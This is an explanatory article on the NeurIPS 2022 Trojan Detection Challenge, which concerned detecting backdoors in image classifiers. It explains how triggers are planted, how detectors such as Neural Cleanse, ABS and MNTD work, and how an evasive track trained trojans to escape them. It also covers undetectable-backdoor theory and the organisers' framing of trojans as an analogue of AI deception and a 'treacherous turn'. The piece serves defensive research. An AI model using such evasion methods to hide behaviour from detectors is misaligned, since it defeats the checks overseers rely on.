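# The NeurIPS 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge: its tracks and results

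## What the challenge asked and how it was run

The Trojan Detection Challenge was a machine-learning competition that ran from July to November 2022 as part of NeurIPS, one of the field's main research conferences. It focused on neural trojans, also called backdoors, which are behaviours that somebody plants in a neural network and that stay dormant until a chosen pattern appears in the input. Entrants received thousands of small image classifiers and had to work out which ones contained trojans and what those trojans did. In one track, they instead built trojaned networks designed to evade detectors.

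### What a trojaned network is

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) started with one that finds US traffic signs in photographs and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They poisoned its training data by copying photographs of stop signs, pasting a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto each copy and relabelling the copies as speed-limit signs. They then trained the network on the original and altered photographs together. On ordinary photographs, it performed about as well as a network trained on clean data, with an average accuracy of 89.3% against 90.0%. But it classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the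 network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The yellow square is the trigger, the input pattern that activates the trojan. "Speed limit" is the target label, the class that the network outputs when the trigger is present. A clean network is one trained without a trojan. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that the network assigns to the target label, which is 90.3% here. This trojan affected images of only one class, while the triggers in the challenge sent images of any class to the target label.

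Ordinary testing misses this kind of tampering. A customer who has bought or downloaded the traffic-sign network will test it on their own photographs, none of which has a yellow square in the right place, and will see an accuracy close to what the seller promised. Accuracy on clean images of speed-limit signs did fall from 88.3% to 82.9%, but accuracy on warning signs rose and the average barely changed. A customer with no untampered network for comparison would have had no reason to suspect tampering. The customer also can't feasibly try every trigger, because a five-by-five patch of black or white pixels allows about 33 million patterns, and each could appear in many positions in the image.

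The challenge concerned defenders who have only the finished network and have never seen the trigger. Their task is harder than that of defenders who can inspect the training data for poisoned examples or watch a running system's inputs for images that carry a trigger. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues call this model-level detection in their report on the competition, *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2023). A company could use it to scan a network from a public model-sharing library before using the network. The organisers let defenders run the network on any number of clean images of the kind it was built for.

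### Why the answer was open in 2022

The organisers asked on the official website, Trojan Detection Challenge (2022), whether the attacker or the defender has the advantage when the attacker designs the trojan to be hard to find. They had evidence for both answers.

Published detectors did well against standard attacks, often with an AUROC above 90%. Most of the competition's results use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A detector gives every network a suspicion score, and AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned network gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. A value well below 50% means the detector tends to give clean networks higher scores than trojaned ones, so reversing its scores gives a working detector. With 500 networks of each kind, there are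 250,000 possible pairs, and a detector with an AUROC of 90% misranks 25,000 of them.

AUROC measures ranking and involves no cut-off. Someone deciding whether to accept a particular download has to choose a cut-off, and then cares how many clean networks the detector would wrongly flag. The organisers also recorded the false-positive rate at the cut-off where a detector catches 95% of trojaned networks, but only as a secondary metric.

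The good detection results came from experiments in which the attackers had mostly made no effort to hide, and theory gave some reason to think that such effort would make detection harder. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. The result holds for any model if the tester can only query it. For two simple kinds of model (one built on random Fourier features, the other a random network with a single hidden layer), it holds even if the tester sees every weight and all the training data. These constructions are far from the deep networks that people train in practice, so the proof did not settle whether attackers could evade detection in those networks.

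Later work identified a case where such protection is impossible. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved that if a backdoor enters a model only through the labels of poisoned training data, a defender can always learn it from as many labelled examples of the trigger condition as the attacker used. By contrast, the fully inspectable constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues work through the randomness of training. Entrants in the challenge had no trigger examples, so Kaneko's theorem would not have answered the organisers' question either.

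The organisers said they were motivated by more than the security of image classifiers. They argued that future AI systems might deceive people because deception helps an agent reach its goals or win approval, and might then take a "treacherous turn", bypassing human control once they had enough leverage. They regarded trojans, which also behave normally until some condition is met, as the closest existing analogue of that risk and so as a way to study it on a small scale.

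### Two rounds and five contests

Government researchers had already set up a trojan-detection competition, the NIST TrojAI competition, in 2019, and it covered many domains and tasks. Mazeika and colleagues described the 2022 challenge's track for attackers as entirely new, along with its last round, in which the detectors faced an attacker's work.

The primary round had four contests and the final round had one. The table shows how they were arranged, based mostly on the challenge's *Tracks* page. MNIST, which appears in two rows, is a standard collection of handwritten digit images.

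| Contest | Task | Data | Metric | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan detection | Tell trojaned networks from clean ones | 1,000 networks each for training, validation and test; half trojaned | AUROC | Higher |
| Target-label prediction | Name the class that the trojan forces | 500 training, 500 validation, 1,000 test; all trojaned | Accuracy | Higher |
| Trigger synthesis | Mark the location and shape of the trigger | 500 training, 500 validation, 1,000 test; all trojaned, with patch triggers | IoU | Higher |
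| Evasive trojans | Build 200 trojaned MNIST networks that detectors miss | 200 clean networks and 200 attack specifications | Highest AUROC among a fixed set of detectors | Lower |
| Final round | Tell evasive trojaned networks from clean ones | 1,000 MNIST networks, half trojaned; no training set | AUROC | Higher |

In the first three contests, teams received the answers for the training networks but not for the validation and test networks. A team could use the training networks to develop a method, run it on the other networks and send its predictions to a server that held the answers. The organizers officially grouped the second and third contests into one "Trojan Analysis Track", reasoning that a defender who has found a trojan will next want to know what it does. For trigger synthesis, the answer was a trigger mask, which is the set of pixels that the patch covers, without its colours.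 IoU, or intersection over union, is the area that the predicted and true masks share, divided by the area that they cover together.

In the evasive track, entrants trained trojaned networks designed to escape detection. Each of the 200 specifications fixed a trigger and a target label, and entrants could use any training procedure to meet it. The server first rejected any submission with an average attack success rate below 97%, since a trojan that barely works is easy to hide. It then ran several detectors and kept the highest AUROC, so an entrant had to evade all of them. One detector was trained anew on each entrant's submitted networks, so it could adapt to the entrant's method.

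For the final round, the organisers trained a new set of networks using one of the three best methods from the evasive track. They supplied no labelled examples this time and expected teams to use their existing detectors unmodified.

Inviting the public to invent trojans that detectors miss could help attackers, and Mazeika and colleagues addressed this risk in their report. They argued that new attacks in this field had regularly led to defences that neutralised them, and that if undetectable trojans are possible, defenders are better off knowing. They had also limited the track to toy networks. This seems the strongest of their reasons, because a trojaned digit reader poses no danger, though the method used to train it may well work on other networks.

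### Rules, money and calendar

Teams could submit five times a day on the validation networks but only five times in total on the test networks, which decided the ranking. The cap matters because each score reveals a little about the hidden answers, and a team with unlimited attempts could tune its predictions to them. In the challenge's *FAQ*, the organisers limited each team to one account and warned that opening more to get round the cap would lead to disqualification.

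A ban on training additional networks for the detection and analysis contests affected what entrants could build more than any other rule. Without it, a team with plenty of computing power could have produced thousands of trojaned and clean networks and trained a detector on them. Teams could still alter copies of the supplied networks, as long as they trained none from scratch. From 12 August, the rules also explicitly allowed teams to use statistics of the unlabelled validation and test networks, for instance by clustering them. Another rule excluded features that clearly exploited loopholes in how the organisers had saved the files.

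The organisers enforced the training ban through an honour system, but they also required winning teams to submit their code, which they read manually. This gives some assurance that the prize-winning entries followed the rule, and much less about the rest of the leaderboard.

Eleven researchers organised the competition, most of them at the University of Illinois, UC Berkeley, Stanford and the University of Washington. The conference page, *The Trojan Detection Challenge* by Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, lists them all. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, counts the contest among its own projects. Its *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) puts the budget at about $65,000, of which $50,000 was prize money.

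The organisers named the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy as their sponsor on the website and thanked it for the prize fund in their report. Open Philanthropy describes a $1,433,000 grant to the Center for AI Safety that paid for, among other things, prizes at safety-related competitions at NeurIPS 2022, and the prize fund presumably came from this grant. An earlier backer, the FTX Future Fund (2022), included $50,000 for the challenge's prizes in a public update on its grants that summer, but the organisers don't mention it on the website or in the report.

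According to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Prizes* page, the detection track offered $17,000 for its top three teams, the other three primary contests offered $8,000 each, and the final round offered $4,500. There were also $500 awards for methods that needed fewer than 50 training networks and for the best teams among those that had received computing credits. The credits, worth $100, were for student teams that could not otherwise have taken part. The team that won the evasive track could enter the final round but not win a prize there, because the organizers planned to use its trojans in that round.

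Server maintenance delayed the start by three days, to 18 July, and the dates slipped a little further in the autumn. On the competition server, the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Detection Track* (2022) page lists the validation phase as opening on 19 July and the test phase on 17 October. The primary round closed on 24 October. In the final round, from 2 to 5 November, teams had three days to run their detectors on the new networks. These dates are at midnight UTC, so the organisers' own announcements often give the day before. The final leaderboards followed on 27 November. In the forum post *How to join the competition workshop*, Mazeika (posting as mmazeika, 2022) invited entrants to an online workshop on 8 December, where the programme included talks on the winning methods.

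In all, 193 teams joined the competition, but only 70 of them submitted anything. Those 70 made 1,210 submissions, or about 17 each.

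## The networks, the planted trojans and the existing detectors

### Four image sources, three kinds of network

The organisers used four image collections that often appear in research on trojans and paired each with one type of network.

| Source | Images | Classes | Size in pixels | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 10 | 28 × 28, greyscale | Convolutional network with five layers |
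| CIFAR-10 | Objects and animals | 10 | 32 × 32, colour | Wide Residual Network |
| CIFAR-100 | Objects and animals, in finer classes | 100 | 32 × 32, colour | Wide Residual Network |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 43 | Resized to 32 × 32, colour | Vision transformer |

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, layer after layer. A Wide Residual Network does the same with more filters per layer, and has extra connections that carry a layer's input past it. A vision transformer cuts the image into tiles and computes how each tile relates to the others. Mazeika and colleagues wanted this variety to make the evaluation more robust. But transformers appear only with traffic signs, so if a detector does badly on the GTSRB networks, it is unclear whether the architecture or the images are the cause. The organisers left out language models because hard-to-detect trojans for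 them were still unexplored.

Entrants had 8,000 networks to examine, totalling more than 60 GB. Of these, 3,000 were for detection, 2,000 each for target-label prediction and trigger synthesis, and 1,000 for the final round. The organisers divided the 7,000 outside the final round evenly among the four sources. The triggers and target labels for the final round's MNIST networks came from the same distribution as in the detection track (mmazeika, 2022, *Final Round Dataset*). The organisers also trained 600 clean MNIST networks for the evasive track, gave 200 to entrants and kept 400 for the server's tests.

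Dividing the labelled data this way leaves few examples in each group. The detection track's training set has 250 networks per source, 125 clean and 125 trojaned, and only about half of the trojaned ones have patch triggers. By comparison, an ordinary digit classifier is trained on 60,000 images.

Each example is also far larger than an image. An MNIST image consists of 784 numbers, one per pixel. The 1,000 MNIST networks in the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Final Round Dataset* (2022) take up 851.3 MB, or about 0.85 MB each. At the usual four bytes per number, each network contains roughly 210,000 numbers, about 270 times as many as an image. The Trojan Detection Challenge's *Detection Track Test Set* (2022) mixes all four sources and takes up 7.7 GB. If its MNIST networks are the same size as those in the final round, the others average about 10 MB, or 2.5 million numbers, compared with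 3,072 in a small colour image.

A detector that read every parameter of the MNIST networks would have 250 training examples with some 210,000 numbers each, so it could easily find patterns that separate the training networks by chance. The detectors that existed in 2022 mostly avoided this problem by running the network and measuring some aspect of its behaviour.

### The planted trojans

The organisers assumed an attacker who trains a network and releases it on a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face or PyTorch Hub. This attacker controls the whole training process and can use that control to hide the trojan, whereas an attacker who only adds poisoned images to someone else's dataset has no influence over the rest of the training.

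The challenge had two kinds of trigger. A patch attack, based on the BadNets method of Gu and colleagues, covers a small rectangle of the image. A blended attack mixes a pattern faintly into the whole image. In an early example, which Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) reproduce in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, the pattern is a Hello Kitty drawing spread across a photograph. Xu and colleagues describe both kinds with one formula:

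x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · ((1 − α) · t + α · x)

Here x is the original image, x′ the triggered one and t the trigger pattern. The mask m is 1 for pixels the trigger affects and 0 elsewhere, and α is the trigger's transparency. In a patch attack, m is 1 inside the rectangle and α is 0, so the pattern replaces the image there. In a blended attack, m is 1 everywhere and α is high. Xu and colleagues used α between 0.8 and 0.95 in their own experiments. With α at 0.9, a mid-grey pixel of brightness 0.5 under a white trigger pixel of brightness 1 becomes 0.55, a change a person would hardly notice.

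Almost everything about the triggers was random. Each patch had its own size and position, and each of its pixels was black or white with equal probability. For trigger synthesis, the organisers drew the three colour channels separately, so each pixel had one of eight colours. For blended triggers, they drew each value uniformly between 0 and 1, so the pattern looked like coloured static (grey static on MNIST). They also picked the target labels at random. A detector therefore gained little by memorising the training networks' triggers, because each new network would have a different trigger.

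The challenge's triggers worked on images of every class, a design known as all-to-one. Gu and colleagues also built a digit classifier with a different kind of trojan, whose trigger raised every digit by one, turning a 3 into a 4 and a 9 into a 0. Neural Cleanse and ABS, two of the organisers' three main baseline detectors, assume an all-to-one trojan, and the challenge's trojans fit that assumption.

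The organisers inserted the trojans in a way that made them harder for existing detectors to find. They added each trojan by fine-tuning a clean network, which means continuing its training, rather than by training a network from scratch in the standard way. As they did so, they kept the network similar to clean ones. They also trained for specificity, so that the network would respond to its own trigger and behave normally on other patterns. Specificity also gives the trigger synthesis contest a well-defined answer, since a less specific network might respond to several triggers. According to the Trojan Detection Challenge website, the organisers' experiments confirmed that the baseline detectors did substantially worse on these trojans than on standard ones.

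### Neural Cleanse: searching for a small trigger

In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues treat a trojan as a shortcut. Making a clean network classify every digit as a 7 takes a large change to the images, but a patch of 16 pixels may be enough if the network has a trojan with 7 as its target label. For each label, their detector estimates the smallest change that makes the network assign that label to every image.

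The search has two unknowns: a pattern Δ, which holds colours, and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. The mask values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, which allows the computer to improve them in small steps. For a label y, the detector minimises

loss(y, f((1 − m) · x + m · Δ)) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean images x, where f is the network under examination. The first term is small when the network assigns the altered images to y. The second is the sum of all the mask values, roughly the number of pixels covered, multiplied by a weight λ. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the pattern keeps working on more than 99% of the images. This kind of search is known as trigger inversion. It produces one candidate trigger per label, so a CIFAR-100 network needs 100 searches.

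The detector then checks whether any mask is suspiciously small. It finds the median mask size and each mask's distance from that median. It then multiplies the median of those distances by 1.4826 to estimate the ordinary variation in size. A label's anomaly index is its mask's distance divided by this estimate. Wang and colleagues treat a label as infected if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

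Suppose the ten masks for a digit classifier have sizes 12, 50, 54, 58, 60, 62, 64, 66, 70 and 75. The median is 61, and the median distance from it is 6, which is scaled to about 8.9. The mask of size 12 is 49 below the median, so its index is 49/8.9, or about 5.5, and the detector flags its label. If the smallest mask had size 48 instead, its index would be about 1.5 and the detector would flag no label.

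In the original experiments, all six trojaned networks had an index above 3, while their clean counterparts stayed below 2. For an MNIST network with a 4 × 4 pixel trigger, the search found a mask of total size 12 at the trigger's location.

The organisers' training method could shrink this gap in two ways. The more a trojaned network resembles a clean one, the less the target label should stand out from the rest. Specificity probably also makes the search harder, because the search has much less to guide it when a half-correct trigger has no effect on the network's output.

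Large triggers are also a problem because the test depends on the trigger being small. In *ABS* (2019), Liu, Lee and colleagues tested one type of CIFAR-10 network with Neural Cleanse, which found every trojan whose trigger covered 4% of the image or less and none whose trigger covered more than 6%. A blended trigger covers the whole image, yet Xu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 89.9% for Neural Cleanse on ordinary blended trojans in MNIST networks. A small pattern may set off some of those trojans, even though the attacker trained them with a large one.

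### ABS: stimulating single neurons

ABS stands for Artificial Brain Stimulation, which Liu and colleagues named after the practice of applying a current to parts of a living brain and observing the effect. A neuron in an artificial network is a unit that computes a single number, its activation, and passes it on. Liu and colleagues reasoned that training a trojan into a network usually leaves some neuron acting as a switch for the target label.

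To find the neuron that switches the trojan on, ABS runs the network on a clean image and records the activations. It then varies one neuron's activation, holds the others in the same layer fixed, and records the score of every output label. In the paper's example, a neuron has an activation of 20 on a normal image, and the score for "car" rises sharply when the activation nears 70. Any clean image will do, because the trigger is supposed to work on all of them. One image per class was enough in the experiments.

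Many benign neurons also raise the score of some label, so ABS ranks the neurons. For each neuron and label, it takes the smallest rise across all the images, which removes neurons that matter only for certain images. It then subtracts the neuron's second-largest rise from its largest. The difference is small for a neuron that detects a feature common to two classes, because it raises both labels' scores, and larger for a trojan neuron, which raises only one.

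Next, ABS tries to build a trigger for each of the ten top-ranked neurons by searching for a small pattern that strongly activates that neuron without affecting the others in its layer. This usually fails for a benign neuron, because the same parts of the image affect many neurons at once. If the search produces a pattern, ABS pastes it onto held-out images and counts how many switch to the same label.

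Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 trojaned and 144 clean networks and detected over 90% of the trojans in most settings. The task is hard because clean networks can also have triggers that nobody planted. For one clean CIFAR-10 network, ABS produced a "trigger" that sent 80% of images to a single class. Some false triggers sent images to the deer class and looked like antlers. Most deer in CIFAR-10 have antlers, and the networks relied on them so heavily that antlers worked much like a planted trigger.

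ABS assumes that a single neuron can raise the target label's score, and Liu and colleagues warn that more advanced attacks may break this assumption. Fine-tuning that keeps a trojaned network close to clean ones could well do so if it spreads the trojan's effect over many neurons that each change only slightly. ABS could stimulate groups of neurons instead, but the number of possible groups is enormous.

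### MNTD: learning which questions to ask

Neural Cleanse and ABS examine one network at a time and need no others for comparison. Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD) learns from examples. It is a meta-network, a classifier that takes another network as input, and Xu and colleagues designed it to work without access to that network's parameters.

MNTD starts with ten query images of random noise. It feeds them to a network and records the network's score for each class. For a ten-class network, such as an MNIST network with about 210,000 parameters, this yields 100 numbers, which MNTD joins into a single list. A small two-layer classifier then turns the list into a suspicion score.

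Random noise makes poor queries, because trojaned and clean networks respond alike to most inputs. MNTD therefore trains the queries along with the classifier. Every step from query pixel to suspicion score is differentiable, so the computer can work out how a slight change to each pixel would affect the errors on the training networks, and adjust the pixels to reduce them. In symbols, it minimises

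Σᵢ L(META(Rᵢ(X); θ), bᵢ)

over both the query images X and the classifier's parameters θ. Rᵢ(X) is the list of answers from training network i, bᵢ is 1 if that network has a trojan and 0 if it doesn't, and L is the penalty for a wrong score. The finished queries need not resemble any real image or trigger. They only have to draw different answers from the two groups of networks.

Xu and colleagues trained their own example networks, 2,048 clean and 2,048 trojaned, with a wide variety of triggers. On standard MNIST trojans, MNTD reached an AUROC of 99.8% for patches and almost 100% for blended triggers, compared with 92.0% and 95.5% on CIFAR-10. The challenge's rules did not let entrants train their own example networks, but this was not necessarily a serious handicap. Xu and colleagues still got good results on patch trojans in MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 128 networks of each type, almost exactly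 the number the detection track supplied per source.

MNTD relies on any consistent difference between the answers of trojaned and clean networks. It makes fewer assumptions than Neural Cleanse or ABS because it does not depend on the size of the trigger or the behaviour of a particular neuron. Training trojaned networks to resemble clean ones shrinks the differences that MNTD's queries are meant to expose. Specificity removes another source of difference, because a query that partly resembles a trigger no longer gets an unusual answer.

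### Two simpler detectors

In the evasive track, the server ran MNTD alongside two detectors that need no training, one based on accuracy and the other on specificity. Mazeika and colleagues name the accuracy-based detector in the competition report but don't describe it there. Presumably it computes a network's suspicion score from its accuracy on clean images, on the assumption that learning a trojan slightly lowers that accuracy.

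Trojans do lower accuracy on clean images, but only slightly. Wang and colleagues' trojaned MNIST network classified 98.54% of clean images correctly, and its clean counterpart 98.88%, a difference of 34 images in 10,000. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, average accuracy fell from 61.3% to 61.2% with patch trojans and to 59.5% with blended ones. Someone who downloads a single network can't tell a loss of this size from bad luck in training. A detector that ranks hundreds of networks with the same architecture and training data can make some use of the difference. The difference should shrink when the trojaned network starts out as an accurate clean one and stays close to it.

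The specificity-based detector, described on the organisers' website, adds random triggers to ordinary images, runs the network on them and averages the resulting class probabilities. It then computes the entropy of the average, −Σ p log p, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. The suspicion score is the negative of this entropy, so a network scores high if its predictions concentrate on a few classes.

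If random triggers don't affect a confident ten-class network, and it is tested on an equal number of images from each class, the average probability of each class is 0.1 and the entropy (with natural logarithms) is 2.30. If the network instead has a crude trojan that half of the random triggers set off, the target label's average rises to 0.55, the other nine fall to 0.05 each, and the entropy drops to 1.68. The detector doesn't need to find the real trigger, because a crude trojan responds to so many imitations. The organisers trained their own trojans not to respond to imitations, which removes this cue.

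### The organisers' versions of the detectors

The organisers did not run the original code for Neural Cleanse or ABS. Neural Cleanse was written in the programming framework TensorFlow, so they wrote their own version in another framework, PyTorch. ABS had a PyTorch version that worked only for certain architectures, so they adapted it to the challenge's networks. At the end of October 2022, after the primary round had closed, mmazeika (2022) told entrants in *Primary Round Concluded* that the organisers had not yet asked the original authors to check either version. There was less reason for doubt about MNTD, because three of its authors also co-wrote the competition report.

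A low score for Neural Cleanse or ABS could therefore have causes other than well-hidden trojans. The new code may have worked less well than the original. The method may also not have suited the architecture. A quarter of the networks in the primary round's detection and analysis contests were vision transformers, which neither Wang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues had tested. Even on ordinary patch trojans in CIFAR-10 networks, Neural Cleanse had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance, when Xu and colleagues ran it.

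The evasive track provides better evidence that the evasive training made trojans harder to detect, because the organisers could compare standard trojans with their own. The highest AUROC among that track's detectors was 94.1% on the standard trojans and 73.9% on the evasive ones. Those detectors were MNTD and the two simpler ones, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the trouble with Neural Cleanse and ABS came from the new code.

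Small differences between baseline scores also deserve caution. In July 2022, the organisers had to replace the detection track's validation networks, and MNTD's AUROC was 9 points lower on the new set. In *Addition to the competition rules & new validation set*, mmazeika (2022) attributed the drop to random variation in the triggers and target labels, and expected the order of the methods to stay much the same. The three main baselines finished only about 11 points apart in the detection track, so their order matters less than how far all three scored below the entrants' detectors.

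## Detection track: telling trojaned networks from clean ones

In the detection track, teams gave each of 1,000 test networks a suspicion score, and the server measured how well the scores ranked the 500 trojaned networks above the 500 clean ones. The three best teams ranked the networks almost perfectly, although established detectors ranked the same networks badly. The AUROC figures below come from Mazeika and colleagues. The last column converts each figure into the number of misranked pairs, out of 250,000 possible pairs of one trojaned and one clean network.

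| Detector | AUROC | Misranked pairs (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Exness (1st) | 99.98% | 50 |
| QCRI (2nd) | 99.96% | 100 |
| HRI (3rd) | 99.5% | 1,250 |
| Neural Cleanse | 73.7% | 65,750 |
| MNTD | 63.4% | 91,500 |
| ABS | 62.9% | 92,750 |

All 50 of Exness's errors could come from a single clean network that outscored 50 trojaned ones. QCRI made about 50 more errors, so one network could also account for the difference between first and second place. The ranking used the best of each team's five submissions (mmazeika, 2022, *Test phase has started*), which is another reason to give little weight to a gap of 0.02 points. The organisers hid the scores during the test week, so teams couldn't use one submission's score to improve the next.

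Someone screening downloads would care more about false alarms, and the number of misranked pairs limits these too. Suppose Exness had set its cut-off to catch 475 of the 500 trojaned networks (95%). Each clean network above the cut-off would outrank the 25 trojaned networks below it, creating at least 25 misranked pairs. There were only about 50 such pairs in total, so the detector could have wrongly flagged at most two of the 500 clean networks.

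MNTD is the fairest baseline for comparison because, unlike Neural Cleanse and ABS, it was trained on the same labelled networks as the entrants' detectors. But it uses only a network's outputs on a set of queries, while entrants could also use the weights. Entrants also had three months to tune their methods to these particular networks, which probably explains some of the gap. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that a trojan's ability to evade existing detectors does not give strong assurance that it will evade new ones.

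### The Exness method

The winning team were Pavel Pleskov, Nikita Benkovich and Roman Smirnov, three employees of the trading company Exness. They had one working day a week for the competition and ran their experiments on a computer Pleskov had built. In Exness' *What stands behind winning the Trojan Detection Challenge featured on the NeurIPS* (2022), Pleskov recalled three successive approaches to the main task but gave no technical details. The first put the team ahead on the leaderboard. The second restored the lead after rivals caught up, and the third did so again near the end.

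Mazeika and colleagues briefly describe one method. The team computed simple summary statistics of each layer's parameters, combined them into one list per network, and trained simple regressors (models that predict a number from other numbers) on the lists. A regressor would learn from networks labelled 1 for trojaned and 0 for clean, and its prediction for a new network would be the suspicion score.

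The organisers don't list which statistics Exness used. Teams in TrojAI, the US government programme behind the earlier NIST competition, used similar methods, and the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), gives a typical selection. It includes the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation of the weights, and measures of how lopsided their distribution is and how heavy its tails are. If Exness had used eight such numbers per layer, it would have reduced a five-layer MNIST network to 40 numbers, few enough for a regressor to learn from 250 labelled examples.

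In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested how well such crude numbers reveal a trojan in image classifiers from TrojAI. They used the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights. Clean and trojaned networks overlapped so much in their average norm that it did no better than guessing, even though a trojaned network might be expected to have larger weights because it has to react strongly to a small pattern. But when they gave a standard classifier the norm of every layer separately, it labelled 64% of unseen networks correctly. The useful information was in the pattern across layers, which is kept when the norms are joined in a list but lost when they are averaged. Huster and colleagues had no strong explanation for why these features worked.

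The organisers were also surprised, because a network has far more parameters than an image has pixel values. They thought the result suggested that it may be hard to insert a trojan without leaving a large mark on the parameters.

### What Exness did with the transformers

Mazeika and colleagues say the summary statistics performed well on the MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks. They don't mention the fourth group, the vision transformers for German traffic signs. A short calculation shows that Exness must still have had a method that worked on them.

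Suppose a detector ranked the other three groups perfectly but guessed at random on the transformers. It would do best by scoring all the transformers below every other trojaned network and above every other clean one. Its only errors would then be among the 15,625 pairs in which both networks are transformers. It would get half of those wrong, making about 7,800 errors, for an AUROC of 96.9%. Exness made about 50 errors. Even if all of them were in the transformer pairs, its AUROC on transformers alone would be 99.7%.

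The method remains unclear. Mazeika and colleagues say that Exness relied partly on trigger inversion, and that most winning teams used different methods for different sources and architectures. Exness may therefore have searched for triggers in the transformers, but the organisers don't say so, and it may have used trigger inversion only in the two analysis contests, where it came third.

A team with a separate method for each source also had to put its scores on a common scale. If the server computed one AUROC over the whole test set, three-quarters of the pairs matched a trojaned network from one source with a clean network from another. If the regressor for digits generally gave higher scores than the one for traffic signs, the combined scores would have ranked many of those pairs wrongly, even if each regressor ranked its own group perfectly.

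Even less is known about the other two teams. No public description of QCRI's method is known. Mazeika and colleagues name HRI among the teams that used trigger inversion but don't say in which contest. They may be referring to the analysis contests, since HRI won both and trigger inversion is an obvious tool for them. The workshop programme, NeurIPS's *Descriptions of winning methods* (2022), gave ten minutes to the first-place team in each track, so Exness had the detection slot and the runners-up had none. The organisers later posted a recording on the Trojan Detection Challenge website, but no transcript is known. Prize winners did not have to publish their code, and none of the three teams appears to have released its detection code.

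### A flaw in the validation networks

A saved network file may contain accidental traces of how the network was made. This is a problem for detectors that read the file, though MNTD largely avoids it. On 20 July 2022, two days after the competition opened, mmazeika announced that a participant had found such a loophole in the detection track's validation networks.

The announcement didn't identify the flaw, but a rule the organisers added the same day hints at their concern. It banned "features that are clearly loopholes" and gave two examples. The first was a difference in Python classes, the named pieces of code that define a network and can be stored with it. If the organisers had used one class for clean networks and another for trojaned ones, a team could have sorted the networks by class name. The second was a counter that some networks keep of how many batches of training data they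 have processed. Since the organisers made each trojaned network by training a clean one further, its counter could end up higher. An attacker could easily rename a class or reset a counter, so a detector that relied on either would be worthless outside the competition.

The rule also permitted every feature derived from the trained parameters, so methods like Exness's were allowed. Entrants could use any trace of the organisers' procedure in the weights, whether or not it had anything to do with trojans.

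On 25 July the organisers released a replacement validation set and deleted all scores on the old one. They marked the original data as deprecated on the download page (Trojan Detection Challenge, 2022). In August an entrant who had not noticed the change asked why the organisers' own MNTD code was scoring only 46% (ildefons, 2022, *my baseline score < leaderboard baseline score*). The entrant had been running it on the old networks, so the server was comparing its predictions with the answers for different networks, which would be expected to give a score near 50%.

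The organisers attributed MNTD's 9-point drop on the new set to chance differences in the triggers and target labels. They told ildefons that retraining the detector should shift the score by no more than a few points, so retraining can't explain much of the drop. For an AUROC in the sixties, a standard formula gives a typical sampling error of about 1.7 points with 500 networks of each kind, or 2.4 points for the difference between two such sets. A 9-point gap is well outside that range, even allowing for retraining. The two sets may also have differed in some way that the organisers didn't identify, but that is a guess from the arithmetic.

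### Learning from unlabelled networks

Another grey area was whether teams could train on the validation set through pseudo-labelling. On 11 August, pavel.pleskov (2022), whose username matches that of Exness's team member, asked about this in the forum thread *Is training on validation set allowed (pseudo labelling)?* The organisers said yes the next day and changed the rules to allow it explicitly.

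Pseudo-labelling enlarges a small set of labelled examples. A team trains a detector on the labelled networks, runs it on the unlabelled ones, and treats its most confident predictions as correct labels. The team then retrains the detector on the enlarged set. Including the validation and test networks could take a team from 250 examples per source to as many as 750. This works only if the first detector is fairly accurate, because otherwise the retrained one learns its mistakes.

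The organisers also allowed teams to use "batch statistics", meaning properties of the unlabelled networks as a group. For example, if a plot of the test networks' summary statistics shows two clusters, the detector only has to work out which one contains the trojaned networks. Half of the networks in each set had trojans, so teams could reasonably look for two clusters of equal size.

A company checking one downloaded network has no such batch and can't assume that half of its downloads are trojaned. Whether Exness used either technique in its winning entry isn't documented. If it did, its 99.98% is partly due to seeing 1,000 test networks at once, and the same detector might do somewhat worse on a single network.

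### A later test with a linear classifier

Little has been published about the winning entries, so the best evidence that a network's weights carry a signal of a trojan comes from Huster and colleagues, who returned to the challenge's networks in 2024. They tested whether a linear classifier, one of the simplest kinds, could separate clean networks from trojaned ones using only their weights.

Their method starts by writing out all of a network's parameters in a fixed order. They keep the 25 blocks of parameters that best separate clean from trojaned networks on their own, because a block with 20 million weights could otherwise crowd out one with 64 that is more informative. To put networks on a similar scale, they divide each block by its standard deviation. They then test every remaining position separately, asking how well the value at that position alone predicts whether a network has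 a trojan, and keep the best 1,000 positions. Finally, they fit a logistic regression, which computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

Here x is the list of 1,000 values, w holds one learned coefficient for each, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the network has a trojan. As any one value increases, p can move in only one direction, up or down. The classifier can't learn, for instance, that a weight is suspicious only in combination with another.

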